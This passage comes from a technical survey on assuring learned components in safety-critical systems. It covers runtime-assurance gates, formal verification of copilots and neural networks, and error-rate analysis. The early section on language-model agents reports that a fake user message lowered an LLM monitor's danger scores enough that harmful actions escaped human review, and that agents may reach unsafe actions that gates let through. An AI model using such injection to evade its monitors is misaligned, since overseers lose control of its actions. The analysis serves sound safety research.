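Developers now put similar gates around language-model agents, which write files, run programs and change computer systems. *GURU* uses language models to interpret what people want, and narrower learned models to propose actions. A rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation makes the final decision. The share of aerodynamic simulations that ran successfully on unfamiliar aircraft shapes rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 cases. This shows that the arrangement is useful, but it does not measure how many dangerous actions the rules engine would stop.

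Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, tested a gate for coding agents more directly. Any one of the gate's detectors, such as those for passwords in files or changes outside the permitted folders, can block an action. He compared the gate with a rule that adds up weighted warnings and blocks an action only when the total reaches a threshold. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, taken from a published example, no single warning could block an action. This rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked.

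The weighted rule matched the gate once its threshold was no higher than its smallest weight, because any single warning was then enough. In a harder test, another company's AI model wrote 124 new cases from a description of the policy, without seeing the gate. The gate let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions. Some of these were outside what its detectors were meant to catch, but it missed 16 of the 62 within their scope. These misses included passwords in connection addresses and settings that silently stopped tests from running. The weighted rule missed the same cases, because combining detectors differently cannot catch a fault that none of them detects.

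In Wan and colleagues' terms, the set of actions this gate admits includes unsafe ones. The safety case therefore has to cover the agent, because an agent that tries many ways to finish a task may come across one of them. Engineers can use geometry to calculate the safe set for an aircraft and a hazard, but they have no comparable formula for a safe change to a program. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) accepts this limit for a gate on changes to cloud computing systems. The gate can enforce the approval procedure, but assurance that an approved change is right remains probabilistic.

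Using a second language model as the gate creates another weakness if the agent can influence what that model reads. Zabolotnii describes a deployment in which a language model rated the danger of each action out of ten, and any score of three or more paused the action until a person decided. In the developers' attack tests, adding a fake message from the user lowered the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below three, so the action would have gone ahead without review.

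### What a gate costs and what it misses

#### Lost performance

A cautious gate stops many actions that would have been safe. Perception Simplex prevented every collision, but it also prevented nine out of ten cars from passing a harmless obstacle. Uncertainty about position makes this worse. If the position of the aircraft in the earlier example could be wrong by 20 pixels, the switching distance would rise from 54.6 to 74.6 pixels, nearly doubling the area around each hazard that the learned controller can't use.

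A larger verified region for the fallback reduces the loss. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two fallback controllers, a slower one that could recover from more situations and a faster one that returned to the path sooner. In the idealised simulation, the robot strayed an average of 0.44 metres before the pair took over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each controller alone, so the learned controller kept control slightly longer. On the real robot, however, the pair let it exceed the one-metre limit in two of the three tests with a ten-cycle look-ahead, while each controller alone kept it within the limit.

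#### Failures that the gate does not check for

A gate enforces only the property that its designers gave it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars that had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They then injected faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. Each design had 108 runs:

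| Design | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex gate for driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Gate that also predicts whether the mission is still possible | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex gate worked as intended, because skipping a checkpoint doesn't cause a collision. Similarly, a gate that kept RESCHU aircraft out of hazards would let them circle without ever inspecting a target. Adding mission rules to the gate helped, but more than a quarter of the missions still failed. Some properties also can't be monitored in time. Zheng and colleagues mention those that depend on future behaviour or on physical states that no sensor can observe.

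#### No safe fallback

Every version of this approach needs a safe fallback for when the gate blocks an action. A car on an empty road can stop, and a drone can often hover. Waiting in a holding pattern is a sensible fallback for an aircraft unless it has declared a fuel emergency. Zabolotnii notes that refusing to act can cause harm, for example by delaying medical care. Handing the decision to a person works only if someone qualified is available in time. When nobody is, Zabolotnii's gate defers or stops the action, which may be the wrong choice in an emergency.

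The fallback may also conflict with another requirement. For example, an automatic turn away from a hazard would need an exception to the rule that no aircraft is rerouted without the operator's confirmation.

### Advice can bypass the gate

The no-bypass condition is hardest to meet when the learned component advises a person. The overload model in RESCHU, for example, affects the aircraft only through the operator. If a cue draws the operator's attention to the wrong hazard, or a warning never appears, the learned component has issued no command for a gate to block.

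Designers can place the gate after the operator, so that it checks the operator's commands too. The operator and the learned adviser then count as a single generator. Wan and colleagues' result holds for any generator, so the gate could keep aircraft out of hazards however bad the advice was. But the software could then overrule the operator, who has the final say in a human-centric system.

Even this arrangement protects only the properties that the gate checks. An adviser might recommend searching an empty field while the missing person is somewhere else. If the operator agrees, the drone flies safely to the field. Every command passes the gate, and the gate has no information that would show the advice was bad.

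Designers can also check the advice before the operator sees it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating language models that advise operators of industrial plants. It judges the recommended action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can correctly identify a cooling fault and then recommend something that breaks a safety procedure or relies on a faulty flow sensor. A recommendation that fails any mandatory check is ineligible, however good the rest of it is. The framework also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as answers when the evidence is poor.

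These checks could remove many bad recommendations, but they don't test how the operator interprets the ones that pass. A recommendation can pass every check and still mislead someone who overlooks a stated uncertainty or stops watching another part of the plant. Misra and colleagues say that the framework hasn't yet been shown to be adequate for human users. The tests by Jäger, Bansal, Tsai and Zabolotnii didn't measure how people respond to advice either, so they can't show how often advice that passes a gate leads an operator to a worse decision. That depends partly on how readily people rely on the software.

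## Can the learned part itself be proved to meet its specification?

A gate can stop a bad command, but when a learned component advises a person, its output goes straight to the operator. Designers would therefore like to prove that the component itself meets its specification. The difficulty depends largely on how the component is built. If-then rules are the easiest to analyse, even after the software has learned something, and neural networks are much harder.

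### A copilot written as rules

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a software copilot for an air taxi, which Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues built in a project that the avionics company Collins Aerospace ran with NASA. They tested it in a flight simulator with a model of the AW609 tilt-rotor aircraft. The copilot helps with takeoff, landing and two kinds of problem, but the pilot always makes the final decision. In the first, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal, and the copilot detects that the GPS position differs from the positions given by a laser sensor and an inertial sensor. In the second, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, the pilot aborts the landing, and the copilot proposes other sites.

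Many of the copilot's requirements came from Crew Resource Management, which trains airline crews to work together. A crew member who reports a problem should wait for the other to acknowledge it, so the copilot has to report a doubtful sensor and wait for the pilot's decision.

The team then made its proof in two stages. It began with an architecture model that had one component for the pilot, one for the copilot and several for the aircraft's sensors. Each component had a contract in AGREE, a tool that uses the assume-guarantee rule described earlier to check whether the components' contracts together imply the properties of the whole system. Under these contracts, the pilot had to agree or disagree with every message that a sensor was unreliable. The copilot had to keep the active sensor, the one the aircraft was navigating by, unless the pilot agreed that it was unreliable and a reliable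 one was available.

AGREE proved several properties of the team from these contracts. One was that if the pilot disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the active sensor does not change. Another was that the aircraft can never have exactly one reliable sensor, because the definition counts a sensor as reliable if its position is close to that of at least one other. If GPS is close to the laser sensor, the laser sensor is also close to GPS, so both are reliable. The same definition would count two sensors as reliable if they drifted off together, and no proof from these contracts would reveal the error.

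These results apply only if the copilot meets its contract, so the second stage was to check the copilot's program. The team had written it in Soar, a framework for building software agents modelled on human reasoning. A Soar program is a set of if-then rules. At each step, Soar finds the rules whose conditions hold, selects an action and carries it out. For example, one of the copilot's rules proposes the action "takeoff" if the aircraft is in its takeoff phase, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9.

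The team wrote a translator that turns such rules into input for the model checker nuXmv. The takeoff rule becomes one line in a list of cases, much like a row in the table for the warning light. In the translated model, the agent alternates between choosing a rule and applying it, as Soar does. The team ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing, with executions of up to 140 steps. The team also had to model the aircraft's behavior, such as how throttle affects altitude. Without this, the model checker produced impossible counterexamples, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle.

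nuXmv verified that the copilot does not change the active sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees.

### The errors that the copilot study found

The team lists nine errors it found through this work: five in the design of the agent, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the expectations about the pilot. Some were ordinary slips. One condition covered throttle values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. Misplaced parentheses in the copilot's requirements affected which sensor it recommended.

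Two of the errors matter more for anyone who relies on such proofs. Soar's variables have no declared types, so the translator has to infer whether each is, say, a whole number or a real number. It got some of them wrong, and a wrong declaration caused nuXmv to prove false properties. The team became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately. Engineers can guard against this by including a few properties they know to be false, because a proof of any of them would show that the model is broken.

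The other error was that the copilot did not check whether the replacement sensor was reliable before recommending a switch. Its AGREE contract required that check, but the property that nuXmv verified covers only a faulty sensor and the pilot's agreement. The copilot could therefore satisfy the nuXmv property and still break its contract, which left a gap between the two stages of the proof. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that they designed the copilot and the architecture model in parallel, and that the nuXmv property captured the intent of the contract without matching it exactly. They noticed the missing check while comparing the two. The property about a disagreeing pilot doesn't depend on this check.

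### Adding a learned threshold

The 2021 copilot had no learned component. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Jennifer Davis reports that the team added one that learned how early a pilot wanted to hear that a sensor might be unreliable. The team then proved each requirement again for the resulting system.

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the copilot in which the designers limited what the software learns. The software sorts the disagreement between sensors into four ranges. It never alerts the pilot in the normal range, and it always does in the highest range, which is beyond a safety threshold. It learns the pilot's preference only for the two ranges in between. During training it scores +1 when its choice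 to alert or stay silent matches what the pilot wants, and −1 when it doesn't.

A simplified version shows why such a system is still provable. Suppose the agent alerts the pilot whenever *e*, the size of the disagreement, is at least *θ*, the learned threshold. The normal range is everything below 5, the safety range is everything from 15 up, and conventional software keeps *θ* between 5 and 15 whatever value is learned. An *e* below 5 is then always below *θ* and causes no alert, while an *e* of 15 or more is always at least *θ* and causes one. This argument holds for every value *θ* can take, so nobody has to repeat it when the pilot's preference changes. The property about a disagreeing pilot doesn't involve *θ*.

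The learning changed one number in a structure the team had already analysed. A proof covering only the value learned so far would have been much less useful, because the next update would have invalidated it.

No such proof shows that the learned threshold suits the pilot. The contracts in Ganeriwala and colleagues' work describe the exchange of alerts and answers, but not how an answer changes the chance of a future alert. The researchers tested that part in simulation, with a script in place of the pilot. The script was set to favor a warning whenever the error reached 9, and the agent learned to warn accordingly, but real pilots may be less consistent.

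A change made by programmers can undermine the old proof more than the learning does. The 2025 version also switches to a reliable sensor automatically if the pilot has not responded within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This is sensible, but it contradicts the 2021 contract, under which the active sensor changes only if the pilot agrees.

The hazard warnings in RESCHU could use the same arrangement. Conventional software would always flash a hazard that an aircraft will reach within 15 seconds, and would never flash one that is in no aircraft's path. The overload model would determine the warnings only in the remaining cases. Analysts could then prove that every threatening hazard flashes at least 15 seconds before contact, or immediately if it first appears closer than that, however poor the model's predictions are. The drawback is that operators would get some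 extra warnings about hazards they had already seen.

Learning can also produce whole rules instead of a single number. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, by Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, describes a Soar agent that learns offline the best way through a pilot's checklist. Engineers verify the new rules, for example that the agent checks every item on the list, before the agent in the aircraft uses them. They can use the same tools as for the hand-written rules because the learned rules are in the same language, but every new batch needs its own verification.

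### What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units called neurons, and it has no such rules to translate. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during fitting, adds up the results, and passes on the sum. In the most common design, the ReLU network, a neuron passes on zero if its sum is negative.

A verifier takes a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of permitted outputs *Y*, and tries to show that

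*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* in *X*

A verifier tries to prove that the learned part meets its specification for every input in a set *X*. It may prove this, find an input in *X* that violates the specification, or run out of time. A proof covers all of *X*, even if *X* is infinite.

Consider a tiny network that scores how likely an operator is to miss a hazard. Its only input, *x*, is the share of the last ten seconds that the operator spent looking elsewhere. It has two neurons, and the score is the difference between them:

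- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)
- score = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The hazard flashes if the score is 0.4 or more. The designers want to prove that it flashes whenever the operator has looked elsewhere at least half the time, so *X* is the interval from 0.5 to 1 and *Y* is the set of scores of 0.4 or more.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can have. Here *h*₁ lies between 0.5 and 1, and *h*₂ between 0 and 0.5. The score is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. The property is true, but the method fails to prove it because the lower bound of 0 is below 0.4. That bound combines the lowest *h*₁ with the highest *h*₂, which can't occur together because both depend on the same *x*.

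One remedy is to split the input set. If the verifier cuts the interval into five pieces of width 0.1, it gets these bounds:

| *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

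The score is at least 0.4 in every piece, which completes the proof. A more precise verifier tracks how the neurons depend on the input and does not need to split the interval. Neither sum is negative anywhere in the interval, so the score is *x* − (*x* − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5.

In a larger network, some neurons are zero for part of the input set and positive for the rest. The verifier may have to treat the two cases separately, and with 300 such neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰). Practical tools avoid checking nearly all of these by computing good bounds first and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

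### From collision avoidance to the tools of 2026

The best-known test case for these tools is a set of 45 networks called ACAS Xu, which advise an aircraft whether and how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can write a property such as "if the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, the advice is never to continue on course".

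The case, introduced in 2017, has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, so there are 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 questions of whether a network satisfies a property. In the original verification, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each question.

The annual competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of questions in the main track. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up answered 3,108, and its developers built it in two months with the help of an AI coding agent.

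The networks varied a great deal in size. Parameters here are the numbers that the fitting procedure sets:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies that a control system is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Advises aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
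| Classifies larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 |

The people who propose the questions often adapt them to the tools, so a success rate of 94% doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. One set of questions uses vision transformers, which involve more complicated calculations than ReLU networks. Its proposers made the networks unusually shallow and narrow to give verifiers a chance of succeeding, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

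Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the worst tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would reduce the need to trust the verifier. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers calculate with exact numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so a property proved by a very small margin could fail on the aircraft's hardware.

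### Proofs around a single example

Most of the proofs about images are local. The verifier starts from one test image and shows that the network gives the same answer for every image that differs from it by no more than a small amount at each pixel. The proof does not cover the next image the camera takes.

The permitted changes are also small. One set of questions in the competition is about whether the network still recognises an object in a room when a robot's camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this might rule out some odd behaviour, but any robot's camera will move more than that in use.

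Stability is harder to prove when larger changes to the image are allowed. Developers can train networks so that verifiers succeed more often, and the competition includes some that sort photographs into ten classes. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, and the verifier could also prove that the answer was stable for 66%. When the permitted change was 8 steps, the network trained for it classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could also prove stability for 35%. A change of 8 steps is barely visible to a person, and fog or a low sun changes an image far more. Even with nearly 17 minutes for each image, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of the questions across six such networks.

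ACAS Xu is easier because its five inputs allow a single property to cover a whole range of flight situations. In some applications, the proof has to cover every state the system can be in. Henzinger and colleagues discuss one example, neural certificates. A certificate assigns a number to each state, negative for every unsafe state and zero or more for the states in which the system may start. If the number can never fall below zero while the system runs, the system never becomes unsafe. Developers can train a network to assign these numbers and check it with a verifier. When the verifier finds a state that breaks one of the conditions, they add that state to the training data and train the network again.

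A certificate has an exact specification, so the only obstacle is the amount of checking. The crudest approach is to lay a grid over all possible states. With 100 grid points per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. In RESCHU, the positions of five aircraft and 18 hazards alone take 46 coordinates, which would need 10⁹² points. Real verifiers are far more efficient, but they also slow down as dimensions are added. The certificates in the competition have at most six dimensions. Henzinger and colleagues instead check the certificate during operation, only for states the system could reach in the next few moments.

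### When nobody can write the specification

Many networks have no formal specification to verify against, and a faster verifier would not fix that. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath point out in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that developers usually train vision networks on labelled examples, without any formal requirements. A verifier needs an exactly defined set of inputs, and nobody can define the set of all images that show a red light.

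One way round the problem is to attach a second network that draws the images. For the taxiing aeroplane discussed earlier, researchers trained an image generator that takes the plane's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings, then joined it to the network that steers. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can check the network's behaviour across a whole range of positions on the taxiway. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover a wet runway or a shadow across the line if the generator never draws them.

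Zheng and colleagues suggest dividing the work differently, because safety requirements concern objects, distances and movements, not pixels. In their proposal, the network turns the camera image into an explicit description of the scene, including how uncertain each item is and which items are unknown. Engineers can then verify the conventional software that acts on the description, but they still need to establish whether the network's description is accurate.

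A missing specification can be the only obstacle to proof, as it is for the overload model in RESCHU. The model is small enough that a verifier, or a person working by hand, could prove a good deal about it. For example, analysts could check that the predicted probability of damage never falls when the operator takes longer to look at the threatened aircraft. The verification competition includes properties of this kind, and they are worth proving because a violation would almost certainly be a fault. But they would also hold for a model whose probabilities were all ten times too low. Designers most want the model to recognise an operator who is about to miss a hazard, and that property has no exact definition.

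### Language models

Large language models present both difficulties. They have billions of parameters, whereas the largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million. Zheng and colleagues describe severe problems of scale and specification when engineers try to verify such models directly. Research on scale has begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that works towards a method for large GPT models. Specification is difficult because an operator may phrase a question in any way, which makes it hard to define which outputs would be correct recommendations.

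Verifiers today can handle a small network placed next to a language model. One set of questions in the competition concerns two chatbot filters, one that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and another that deals with medical queries. A language model first turns the user's sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list. To build a question for the verifier, the researchers took a sentence, generated many variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers. The verifier must show that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

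This improves on testing the variations one at a time. However, the proof starts from the 30 numbers and doesn't cover the language model that produced them. A user might phrase the question in a way that lands outside the box, where nothing has been proved. The method suits a check such as "does this message ask about medication?", but it doesn't extend to judging whether a long answer about medication is right.

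### Replacing the network with something simpler

If a network is too complicated to analyse, engineers can work with an approximation. In the safest version of this idea, the network stays in the system and the approximation appears only in the proof. For a steering network, ArjomandBigdeli and Bak divided the possible states into regions and wrote a simple linear formula for each. In each region the verifier has to show that the network's output *y* stays close to the formula:

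*Ax* + *b* + *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *u*

*A* and *b* define the formula, while *l* and *u* are the largest errors allowed below and above it. Once the error is proved to stay within these limits, engineers can analyse the aircraft with the formula and treat the error as a disturbance of limited size. The system performs as before because its software hasn't changed. However, the proof is more cautious, and with a wide error margin engineers may be unable to show that the aircraft stays on the taxiway even though it always does. A narrower margin needs more regions, each verified separately.

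Designers can also replace the network with the approximation, and a decision tree is an obvious candidate. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether contact is less than 15 seconds away, and each path through the tests ends in a fixed output. Developers can fit a tree to the network's outputs on a large number of inputs. A program can then check a property by going through the paths one by one. With ten tests on each path, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, so the check takes almost no time.

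The tree is usually a less accurate predictor than the network. Its output changes in steps, so it needs ten steps to follow a score that rises evenly from 0 to 1 with an error of no more than 0.05. Dividing each of three inputs into ten ranges gives up to 1,000 paths, and dividing each of ten inputs this way gives up to ten billion. Developers therefore have to choose between a small tree whose output differs from the network's and a large one that people can't read, although a computer may still be able to check it.

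Even if a tree gives the same answer as the network in 99% of test cases, the remaining 1% could consist of unusual combinations of events, which may be why the developers wanted a network. The developers would also have to repeat any trials in which operators did well with the network, because those results aren't evidence for the tree.

In RESCHU, the loss may be small. The plain rule is already a tree with a single question, whether the path crosses the hazard, and the experiments found no significant difference in damage between this rule and the overload model. A tree can rarely replace a network that reads camera images, because the brightness of one pixel indicates almost nothing about whether a traffic light is red.

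## Can measured error rates take the place of a proof?

Some learned components, such as a network that reads camera images, are too complex to prove correct and have no simple replacement. Engineers can still run such a component on thousands of inputs for which they know the right answer, count its errors, and put the error rates into a model of the whole system. The analysis then gives a probability of failure instead of a proof that failure can't happen.

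### A table of errors

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a component gave each answer in each true situation. Suppose designers let the RESCHU overload predictor run silently, without showing any cues, while operators deal with 1,000 threats to their aircraft. Afterwards, the designers use a fixed rule to decide in which of these episodes the operator was overloaded. With invented numbers, the table might look like this:

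| | Predictor flags an overload | Predictor flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator overloaded | 180 | 20 |
| Operator not overloaded | 64 | 736 |

The predictor missed 20 of the 200 overloads, a miss rate of 10%, and raised a false alarm in 8% of the other episodes. The rest of the analysis uses only these rates, so the same method works for a small equation or a network with billions of parameters.

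Suppose also that operators lose the aircraft in 50% of overloads without a cue and in 5% of overloads with one. Since 20% of episodes involve an overload, the share of all episodes that end in a failure from overload is:

0.20 × (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.019, or 1.9%

The failure rate would be 10% with no predictor and 1% with a perfect one. Slightly more than half of the remaining failures come from the one overload in ten that the predictor misses.

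If the true miss rate is 15%, the result is 0.20 × (0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.05) = 0.0235, or 2.35%. The test can't rule this out, because 20 misses in 200 overloads are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate from about 6% to 15%. The other three numbers in the calculation are also estimates, and the figure for cued operators may depend on how many false alarms they have seen.

### When one error leads to the next

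This calculation treats each episode as independent. But on a taxiway, an error by the network moves the plane, and the next image comes from the new position. Engineers can represent this with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The error table gives the probability of each estimate, the controller's rules turn the estimate into an action, and a model of the plane's motion gives the next position.

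*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, the 2023 taxiing study, is the starting point for the later work in this section. It divides the taxiway into five bands and the plane's heading into three ranges, where "straight" means within about 12 degrees of the centre line's direction. These are the network's results for heading on the 11,108 test images:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Correct |
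|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

If a plane starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead, the study's error rates for position and heading give the controller a 61% chance of keeping it straight, a 27% chance of turning it right and a 12% chance of turning it left. After a mistaken right turn, the plane is right of the centre line and pointing right, the heading the network recognises least well. The controller then has a 3.7% chance of turning it further right, past the designers' 35-degree limit. The chance of failing in this way within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

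A model checker adds up all such paths. The team used one called PRISM, which analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. It was this fast because the model includes only the table, not the network or the camera.

The team also tried a safeguard that checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails this check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the test images passed. The network reported the heading correctly for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. With the safeguard, the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell.

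### One table for each condition

A single table of error rates doesn't show how they differ between conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* sorted images from the same taxiing system into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. It then calculated the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway or turn too far over two phases of 20 steps each. The plane had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight.

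| Light in the two phases | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The figure from the single table is ten times too high for a plane that taxies in bright light and far too low for one that taxies in the dark. An airport could use the separate results to allow the system only in good light. The team found a similar pattern for a simulated racing car. Its error probability was up to 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, so it would be much safer on a clockwise track.

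Designers may not know in advance when the light will change. For this case, the team looks for a condition on the plane's position that keeps the probability of an error in any one phase below some limit ε, whatever the light. The condition must also hold again at the end of every phase that passes without an error. Over *k* phases in any order, the probability of an error is then at most:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

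For the taxiing system, the team could show this with ε = 0.306. The bound is 52% after two phases and 84% after five, which is too high to be useful in practice. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, and the bound after ten phases is below 10%. The team warns against taking any of these probabilities literally because the model of the plane is so coarse, and the comparison between bright and dark is more informative than either number.

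### Deliberately pessimistic models

A table can also mislead because its rates are only estimates. The 2023 taxiing study calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but the calculation was too slow to get beyond four steps in two hours. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* instead puts the uncertainty into the model from the start. Its example is a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle, using a learned network to detect it.

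The method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example of 5 metres each.
2. For each bin, replace the measured detection rate with a confidence interval. All the intervals have to be right together, so each needs a higher confidence level than the final result. With 40 bins and a target of 95%, each interval needs 99.875%.
3. Widen each interval further, because the network may detect the obstacle more often at the near end of a bin than at the far end. The team estimates this difference by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

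The model checker then assumes the worst detection rates that these intervals allow.

The team tested the method in a driving simulator. It built the model from 181,000 detection results, collected over 500 runs at a constant speed. In a further 500 runs, with the braking system active, the car crashed 330 times. The pessimistic model's range of safety probabilities included the observed probability for every bin width the team tried, whereas the range from a model with unadjusted measured rates never did. Without the third step, the method worked only with narrow bins.

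This is strong evidence against treating measured rates as exact. The drawback of the method is that it gives a wide range of answers, especially with large bins. Smaller bins reduce the widening in the third step, but each bin contains less data, so the intervals from the second step get wider.

Other researchers replace the table with statistical bounds on the size of the component's errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates a set of states that will contain the vehicle with high confidence, then checks whether this set overlaps any unsafe region. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception component outputs a set of possible states instead of a single best guess, and the table records how often it outputs each set. Both methods still depend on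 test data that resemble real operation.

### How many trials a claim needs

A component that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

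After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below about 0.1%.

The same rule applies to the zero in the taxiing table. The network never output "right" for a plane that was heading left, so the Markov chain gives this error a probability of zero. But there were only 2,101 such images, so the true rate could be as high as 3/2,101, or about 0.14%. Other zero counts are less certain because they come from fewer images. The network never output a position right of the centre for planes at the far left of the taxiway, but there were only 398 of these images, so the true rate could be as high as 0.75%.

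Safety targets for aircraft can be as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that target by testing alone, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Simulators can run faster than real time, but engineers then have to show that the simulator includes the rare conditions that cause failures, and they may not know what those conditions are.

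A Markov chain can produce a figure of one in a billion from much less data. Suppose a plane leaves the taxiway only if the network misreads three images in a row, and tests on several thousand images give an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in a billion. That figure comes from assuming that the three errors are independent, not from observing such a rare event. If a low sun causes all three errors together on one taxiing run in a million, the true failure rate is at least a thousand times higher than calculated.

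Measured error rates can replace a proof when the acceptable failure rate is around 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and perhaps somewhat lower if the system is easy to test. If failures must be much rarer than that, designers need to put the behaviour that prevents them into software they can analyse, as in runtime assurance.

### Errors that come together

Independence is often a poor assumption because consecutive images usually show the same light, shadows and dirt on the lens. In the taxiing study, 17.9% of images fail the check inside the network. Suppose the plane aborts after three failures in a row. If failures are independent, the probability that it aborts on any given attempt to read its position is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. If the failures all come from a dark stretch of taxiway where every image fails, the probability could be close to 17.9%.

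The overload predictor has the same problem. If the eye tracker stops detecting the operator's pupils, the predictor can fail on every run until the tracker recovers, so running twice a second may not give it many chances to catch each overload.

Dependence between results also makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. The 181,000 detection results in the braking study came from 500 runs, about 360 per run, and neighbouring images in a run are very similar. The formula for the confidence intervals assumes that results are independent, so the intervals may be too narrow. A cautious analyst would count runs instead of images, although this would make the intervals much wider.

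Engineers can look for dependence between errors by checking whether the errors in their recordings come in clusters. If they do and the cause is visible, engineers can add it to the model. For example, they can account for light by using separate tables for bright and dark conditions. Once the model includes light, an error in one image is less useful for predicting an error in the next.

### Conditions that differ from the tests

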